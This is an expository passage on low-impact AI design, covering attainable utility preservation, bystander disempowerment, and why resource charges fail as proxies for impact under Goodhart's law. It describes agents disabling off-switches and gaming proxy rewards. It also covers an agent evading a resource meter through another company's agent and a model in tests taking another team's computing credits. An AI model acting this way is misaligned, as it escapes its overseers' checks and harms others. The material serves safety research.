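People may well act to protect their resources from an agent. Suppose the human thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent will take four of their eight units, which would reduce their power by 0.089. The expected loss is about 0.018. Using one unit for a lock that prevents the theft would reduce their power by only 0.014, so the lock is worthwhile, as it is whenever the human puts the chance of theft above about 16%. If the human installs the lock, the agent has caused them to lose a unit without taking anything, and perhaps without ever intending to.

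### Attainable utility preservation

Designers usually don't know what everyone near an agent holds or wants. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty based on the agent's own abilities instead, which they called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies the usual reward function *R* and a set of auxiliary reward functions. The agent's task is still to earn *R*, but it loses reward for changing how well it could do on the auxiliary goals:

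$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here *Qᵢ(s, a)* is the total discounted reward the agent could get on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The fraction is the total change in the agent's abilities, relative to what it could achieve after doing nothing, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty.

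Suppose the report agent has three auxiliary goals, on which it could score 10, 10 and 20 after doing nothing. If it deletes the accident archive, it could score only 4, 10 and 14. The changes add up to 12, so the fraction is 12/40, or 0.3. If it rents a hundred computers instead, it could score 14, 14 and 24. These changes also add up to 12, so the penalty is the same.

AUP penalises an agent for gaining power as well as for causing damage. Turner and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that expects its designers to shut it down. If the agent disabled its off-switch, it would keep the ability to pursue almost any goal. A penalty for lost abilities alone would not discourage this, but AUP would, because it compares the agent's prospects with those it would have after shutdown.

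Changes in an agent's own abilities may indicate side effects because one event often affects many goals. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that depends on what it could have made. Turner and colleagues wanted agents to remain able to pursue the right goal after their designers had corrected a badly chosen reward function. If protecting an agent's ability to pursue many other goals usually protects its ability to pursue the right one, nobody needs to know the right goal in advance. Protecting these abilities may also benefit people who share the agent's surroundings, since they too need clean floors and working machines.

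The auxiliary goals can therefore be quite arbitrary. In their first experiments, Turner and colleagues generated them by giving each state a random reward between 0 and 1.

### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

The first experiments used five gridworlds, simple environments in which an agent moves between squares. The side effects to avoid were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt where it would break, and stopping a pallet on its way to a human. The table shows how many tests each agent passed.

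| Agent | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agent with no penalty | 2 of 5 |
| Relative reachability, a penalty for making states harder to reach | 3 of 5 |
| AUP that penalises only lost abilities | 4 of 5 |
| AUP that looks only one step ahead | 4 of 5 |
| AUP that looks several steps ahead | 5 of 5 |

The two AUP agents that passed four tests both failed the off-switch test. The agent had two steps to disable the switch before being shut down. An agent that looked only one step ahead compared disabling the switch now with waiting a step, when it could still disable the switch. If the only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996, the unscaled penalty for disabling the switch is 1. Comparing disabling the switch with actual shutdown would make the penalty 250.

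In the crate test, five random auxiliary goals were enough for the agent to avoid side effects. Turner and colleagues argue that if the ability to pursue one goal had little to do with the ability to pursue another, they would have needed an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled avoiding side effects. This is good evidence that one agent's abilities tend to rise and fall together, at least in small gridworlds. It is weaker evidence about other people's abilities, because the test with the pacing human records only whether the human disappears on contact, not what the human could otherwise have achieved.

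Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, introduced a harder set of tests and said that AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns points for tasks such as creating grey cells or removing red ones. It earns no points for preserving the green patterns around it, which can fall apart when it walks past.

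In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network to compress images of the game into one number, without giving it any special information about green cells, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. They measured side effects by comparing the final green patterns with those that would have developed without the agent. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

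| Task | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | 28% of the unpenalised agent's | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks, but a much cruder penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its starting state, sometimes did better. It produced fewer side effects than AUP on the second and fourth tasks, where almost nothing changed unless the agent changed it, although the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. AUP's approach of preserving the agent's abilities was therefore most useful where the surroundings changed by themselves.

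The choice of auxiliary goal also mattered. One based on a random formula cut side effects by 48% on the task with yellow cells, but only slightly on the others. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers because more goals had helped in the small gridworlds. When the penalty was too heavy, the agent stopped moving. The researchers also note that an agent might have distant effects that don't change its own abilities.

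Later work has moved away from measuring the agent's own abilities. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models.

### When the loss falls on a bystander

An agent can preserve its own abilities while reducing someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied gridworlds in which an AI assistant helps one person, the user, while a bystander pursues their own goals. The assistant can move boxes that block people's paths. The researchers trained it to increase the user's empowerment, meaning the user's influence over what happens several steps later.

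They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments. A more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. These percentages don't measure how much empowerment the bystander lost.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment overall. Suppose that, over time, the assistant takes ten more actions than the reference assistant that help the user but harm the bystander, and that each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2. Together, these actions lower it by at least 2. If everything else the assistant does raises it by at most 1.5, the bystander ends up worse off.

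Yang and colleagues point out that AUP tracks the agent's own ability to achieve auxiliary goals, so it can miss a bystander's loss. For example, an assistant that can move any box might clear the user's path by leaving a box in the bystander's doorway. The assistant can easily move the box back, so its own abilities hardly change and its penalty is small, even though the bystander can't move the box and has no way out.

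### Measuring two agents' power together

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, directly measured how one agent's power varies with another's. In their gridworlds, one agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human first learns the best policy for each of many reward functions, without an optimised AI present. The AI then learns its own best policies in response to the human's fixed ones. This training order represents an AI that learns much faster than people do.

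Harris and Suo calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of positions, although the human's policies are no longer the best available once the AI has learned. They then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative if positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

The experiments began with a three-by-three grid and varied how similar the agents' goals were. When the human and the AI always had the same reward function, they had equal POWER wherever each was on the grid. The human had slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914), because the AI could use its better position to pursue their shared goal.

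When the reward functions were independent, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5. Harris and Suo created intermediate cases by giving the agents identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation stayed negative until that probability reached about 20%. In this grid, the agents were in conflict even when their goals were unrelated, and the AI's goals had to be somewhat similar to the human's to prevent this.

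They then moved the agents to a maze with 31 open squares and kept their goals independent. They tested one version where the agents could occupy the same square and one where they couldn't. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| Agents | Can share a square | Can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

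Preventing short-sighted agents from sharing a square made them less opposed, because both had less POWER when they stood next to each other, so both did better by keeping apart. The same rule made far-sighted agents more opposed. The AI had the most POWER when it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had little POWER in those positions. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

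The correlations are consistently negative but not very strong. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. The AI's POWER accounts for about 29% of the variation in the human's POWER in the strongest case and about 10% in the weakest, so someone who knew only the AI's POWER could make only a rough guess at the human's.

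The experiments also make conflict more likely than it would be in some real situations. Each agent's rewards depend on the positions of both agents, so the AI's position matters to the human even when neither can block the other. If each agent cared only about its own position and they could pass through each other, the AI couldn't affect the human's POWER. The human also never adapts to the AI, which probably makes the human's losses larger.

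### Scarcity, conflicting goals and use

An agent's power is a reliable sign of what others stand to lose only if resources are scarce, the agent's goals conflict with theirs, and the agent uses its power. If resources are plentiful, the agent can gain more and still leave enough for others. If its goals match other people's, they may be better off when it holds the resources, as the human was with the AI in the centre of the grid. And if the agent never uses its power, others lose only the resources they use to guard against it.

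Taking a scarce resource is already an exercise of power, whatever the agent does with it afterwards. Greater skill, such as a better search method, also gives an agent power, but it takes nothing from anyone until the agent uses it, for example to find personal details that someone wanted to keep private.

These conditions can change while the agent does the same thing. Suppose the report agent rents ten more computers at three in the morning, when the rental company has a thousand idle, so there are still plenty for other customers. If it rents the same ten at nine, when they are the last ones available, a hospital that needs one to process its scans has to wait. The agent gains ten computers and pays the same bill either way.

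## When resource use stops predicting impact

The report agent pays the same for ten computers at nine in the morning as at three, but a hospital has to wait only if the agent uses them at nine. *Leverage* is the impact an agent has per unit of resource it uses. If leverage hardly varied between actions, a resource meter would also measure impact. Two well-documented incidents show how much it can vary.

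### Twelve words and one faulty file

On 23 April 2013, someone got into the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false twelve-word report of two explosions at the White House. Daily Maverick (2013) reports that nearly every US market fell within three minutes and, citing Reuters data, that the S&P 500 briefly lost 136.5 billion dollars in value. Prices recovered soon after the Associated Press and the White House denied the story.

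That figure overstates the lasting damage, because most of the loss was on paper and lasted only a few minutes. The hackers also had to get into the account, at an unknown cost. Even if breaking in had taken a million dollars' worth of work, the hack would have temporarily erased $136,500 of market value for each dollar of that work.

The second incident was an accident. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a configuration update to Windows computers running its software, and the computers crashed and kept restarting. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) describes the update as part of regular operations. The Hacker News (2024) gives the most prominent cause as a mismatch in the number of inputs. The faulty file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. It reached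 about 8.5 million devices, an estimate that TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* attributes to Microsoft. This was under 1% of all Windows devices, according to the same article, yet hospitals and airlines suffered major disruption. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the affected software to come back online.

Sending the faulty file that crashed its customers' computers presumably took CrowdStrike about as many resources as sending a good one, so its resource use that morning could not have been used to predict the crashes. Trying the file on a few machines first would have used slightly more resources and would probably have prevented most of the crashes. Penalizing an agent for using resources can therefore discourage precautions that keep its impact low, such as backups and trial runs.

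### Resources that other people had assembled

Both incidents took little effort at the time because they used resources that other people had already assembled. The Associated Press had nearly two million Twitter followers, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, and a reputation that made traders take the message seriously. Readers retweeted it about 4,000 times in the 15 minutes before Twitter suspended the account, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). In the CrowdStrike case, customers owned the computers and had organised hospitals and airlines around them. They had also installed software that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it has wide access, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals 'root cause' of global Microsoft meltdown*.

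In a sense, both large effects did require large resources, since the Associated Press spent decades building its reputation and CrowdStrike spent years winning customers. A defender of the proxy could count these resources too. But to count everything an action might set in motion, the owner would have to predict the action's effects, which metering was supposed to make unnecessary.

Exceptions to the claim that heavy resource use means large impact are easier to find. Suppose the report agent spends a year on a calculation, using a computer that has no network connection and that nobody else wants, and then erases the result. It uses a lot of electricity, but nothing changes for anyone apart from the effects of generating that electricity.

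### How a charge selects for leverage

By the definition of leverage,

$$\text{impact} = \text{resources used} \times \text{leverage}$$

Suppose the owner now asks the agent to tell the whole town about its report, which requires an impact of 100. The agent could buy advertisements, using 100 units of resources at a leverage of 1. It could pay the local newspaper to publish the report, using 10 units at a leverage of 10. Or it could post the report from the town council's account with a password it has found, using 1 unit at a leverage of 100.

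The agent might choose any of the three plans if there is no penalty for using resources, but if the owner penalizes each unit, its best option is to use the council's account. It then uses a hundredth of the resources the advertisements would have needed and has the same impact. An owner who has learned from ordinary plans that those that use few resources are harmless would wrongly conclude that the penalty had almost eliminated the agent's impact. If another plan used half a unit at a leverage of 400, the agent would prefer it, even though its impact would be 200.

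The charge has this effect because the task requires an impact of a certain size. When an impact is only a by-product of the task, using fewer resources can reduce it. For example, an agent that downloads the accident archive once instead of ten times puts less load on the town's server.

To see what selection does to a correlation, let *x* be the resources a plan uses, *k* its leverage and *I* its impact. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log *I* = log *x* + log *k*. If log *x* and log *k* vary independently across ordinary plans, each with standard deviation *σ*, the correlation between log use and log impact is

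$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

Resource use then accounts for half of the variation in impact on the logarithmic scale, which makes it a fairly good proxy.

Now suppose the agent considers only the plans that use the fewest resources. The table assumes that both logarithms follow a normal distribution and that one standard deviation is a factor of ten. Typical impact is the geometric mean.

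| Plans the agent considers | Correlation between use and impact | Typical impact compared with all plans |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | The same |
| Cheapest half | 0.52 | About 1/6 |
| Cheapest tenth | 0.38 | About 1/57 |
| Cheapest hundredth | 0.30 | About 1/460 |

The correlation falls because the remaining plans all use similar amounts of resources, so their impacts differ mainly because of leverage. The meter becomes worse at showing which of these plans are dangerous, but the charge still works well in this case because typical impact also falls a great deal.

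Resource use predicts impact when leverage is independent of use, but the two are no longer independent once the agent also has to complete a task. If every successful plan has an impact of 100, a plan that uses a tenth of the resources of another must have ten times its leverage. The next table shows what happens when plans that use fewer resources tend to have higher leverage, with the same random variation around the trend as before.

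| Average change in leverage when use falls tenfold | Correlation between use and impact | Average change in impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | Falls tenfold |
| Roughly triples | 0.45 | Falls to about a third |
| Rises tenfold | 0 | None |
| Rises a hundredfold | −0.71 | Rises tenfold |

An owner who measured a correlation of 0.71 before introducing the charge could therefore find afterwards that it had vanished or become negative.

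### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, while discussing monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the idea and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The familiar version of the idea is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

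*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four Goodhart mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant identified, each of which could affect a charge on resources. *Regressional* Goodhart occurs because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly, and an owner who picks plans by cost alone will get some cheap plans with high leverage. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads outside the range where the correlation held. An owner who has only seen agents spend between 50 and 500 dollars has little evidence about a plan that costs one cent.

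*Causal* Goodhart occurs when changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of chatbot answers, which tend to be both longer and better when they are more informative. Selecting for length doesn't necessarily make the answers better. Similarly, ambitious projects tend to have both large bills and large effects, but an agent can cut the bill without making the project less ambitious. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the agent manipulates the proxy, for example by running its work on someone else's account.

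The harm from selection also depends on how extreme leverage can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the sum of the goal and a discrepancy. With a resource charge, the measure is low use, the goal is low impact, and leverage causes the discrepancy. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), stricter selection continues to help if the goal has more extreme values than the discrepancy. As extreme discrepancies become more common, the correlation between measure and goal can shrink to zero, making further selection useless, or turn negative, making it harmful. The false tweet and the faulty update suggest that leverage can be extreme, but two famous incidents can't show how common such extremes are.

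### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this breakdown to define reward hacking, in which an AI system does well by the reward function it optimises but badly by the one its designers had in mind. They start with a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy *π* optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

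$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

Here *J(π, R)* is the policy's average discounted true reward. The definition excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1, because they aren't positively correlated with the true reward to begin with.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The table shows the true reward (higher is better) for three policies. Scores in different rows aren't comparable.

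| Environment | What the proxy rewards | Base policy | Optimised for the proxy | Same, but kept close to the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | High average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | Good outcomes, ignoring political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | Low spending on insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | High scores from a small AI judge | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
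| Tomato garden | Tomatoes that look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The insulin environment comes closest to charging the agent for the resources it uses. The agent chooses doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures their health, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step can leave patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Small savings can therefore do a lot of harm if their effects accumulate.

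In the traffic environment, the true goal was short journeys. A car controlled by the AI stopped permanently on the slip road to a motorway. The cars behind it could never join, so traffic on the motorway moved faster and the average speed rose. A fuel charge would hardly have discouraged this, because a stationary car uses very little fuel.

These experiments show that optimising a correlated proxy can be harmful, but not how often it is. The researchers adjusted the training settings so that agents without a penalty would exploit the proxy. When they added a penalty for departing from the base policy (last column), the same flawed proxies led to better results than the base policy in all five environments. However, these results are for the best penalty strength they tried, which designers couldn't identify this way without knowing the true reward.

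### How much selection a correlation can support

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much the true reward changes:

$$\Delta_R \ge \frac{\Delta_{\tilde R} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Here *R̃* is the proxy, and each *Δ* is the change in average reward when the new policy replaces the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The quantity *χ²* measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy. If the base policy chooses plans at random, *χ²* is 1 when the new policy keeps only half of them, taking each twice as often, and 9 when it keeps only a tenth.

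In the earlier example, we can treat low log use as the proxy and low log impact as the true reward, with a correlation of 0.71. If an agent keeps only the half of its plans that use the least, its average log use falls by 0.80 standard deviations. By the theorem, its average log impact then falls by at least 0.13 standard deviations. If the agent keeps only the tenth that use the least, average log use falls by 1.75 standard deviations, but average log impact could rise by as much as 0.52. Impact would still fall if leverage were independent of use, but an owner who knows only the correlation can't tell whether the two are independent.

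In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train agents to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their limit is slightly tighter but leads to the same conclusion in both cases. Neither limit covers actions that the base policy never takes, for which the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still sometimes took such actions, because the program that estimated how unusual each action was had too little training. If agents in ordinary use never post from the town council's account, a correlation measured on their behaviour gives no information about an agent that does.

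### Resources that the meter leaves out

Instrumental convergence implies one way that a penalty on resource use can fail. If resources are useful for almost any goal, an agent penalised for using some of them still has reason to acquire the others. Money and machine-hours are easy to measure, but information, credentials, reputation and the labour of other agents often aren't.

Suppose the report agent is again searching for a missing accident record, with a penalty of 0.01 per machine-hour that led it to stop after six hours with about a 98.4% chance of success. This time, it can persuade another company's agent to do the searching. After ten hours of the other agent's work, the chance of success is about 99.9%, and the report agent's recorded use is still zero. The other company has lost ten machine-hours. Without the penalty, the report agent would have had no reason to prefer the other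 company's computers to its own.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy that depends on only some of the features that matter can lead to arbitrarily bad results. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes the underlying intuition that omitting some human preferences from an AI's goal can be catastrophic once the AI makes optimal use of resources. A penalty on only the agent's own resource use leaves out what other people use or lose.

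The owner could extend the meter to cover the logins she issues to the agent and the messages it sends to other agents, since she can record both. But she also has to decide how much each item should count. A login that can delete records should count far more than one that can only read them, and she can't set the right weight without knowing what the agent could do with it. Reputation and information are harder still to measure and weight, since the agent may acquire both in the course of ordinary work. As the list of metered items grows, it starts to resemble the list of forbidden side effects that low-impact design was meant to make unnecessary.

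An agent that has a reason to seek unmetered resources won't necessarily do so. It may not notice the opportunity, or it may have learned not to take what belongs to others. In the office tests described earlier, most models rarely took forbidden shortcuts, though one took another team's computing credits.

### Weak agents on ordinary tasks

The best defence of the proxy is that an agent has to be quite capable to find plans that use few resources but have large effects. A weak agent that compares a few ordinary ways to compile a report will probably never think of using the council's account, so penalising its resource use mostly removes waste. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes a pattern in which optimising a proxy improves behaviour up to some threshold and worsens it beyond that. A weak agent may never reach the threshold. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*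 notes that the models it studied were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy, but warns that later ones might be.

A cap can also rule out the largest plans. If the agent can use at most *C* units of resources and no available action has a leverage above *k*ₘₐₓ, then

$$I \le C \times k_{\max}$$

Suppose the report agent has a read-only login and can cause at most 2 units of impact per dollar (*k*ₘₐₓ = 2). A cap of 500 dollars then limits its impact to 1,000 units and prevents it from renting every computer in the region. But if its login also allows it to delete the archive, *k*ₘₐₓ is enormous and the cap offers little protection. The cap is useful only if the owner also limits the agent's access to actions that can have a large impact with little spending.

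A cap also pushes the agent towards high leverage less than a charge does, as long as it allows more than the agent needs. With a cap of 500 units, the agent gains nothing by posting from the council's account instead of buying advertisements for 100. With a cap of 50, it can't buy the advertisements, and both remaining plans have higher leverage. A very tight cap could therefore push the agent towards the plan its owner would like least.

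The maximum leverage also changes as agents improve. The warning about more powerful models dates from 2022. In AISI's more recent tests, newer models completed much longer hacking tasks than earlier ones on the same token budget. If the owner upgrades her agent's model but keeps the 500-dollar cap, her old estimate of what the agent can do with each dollar may be far too low.
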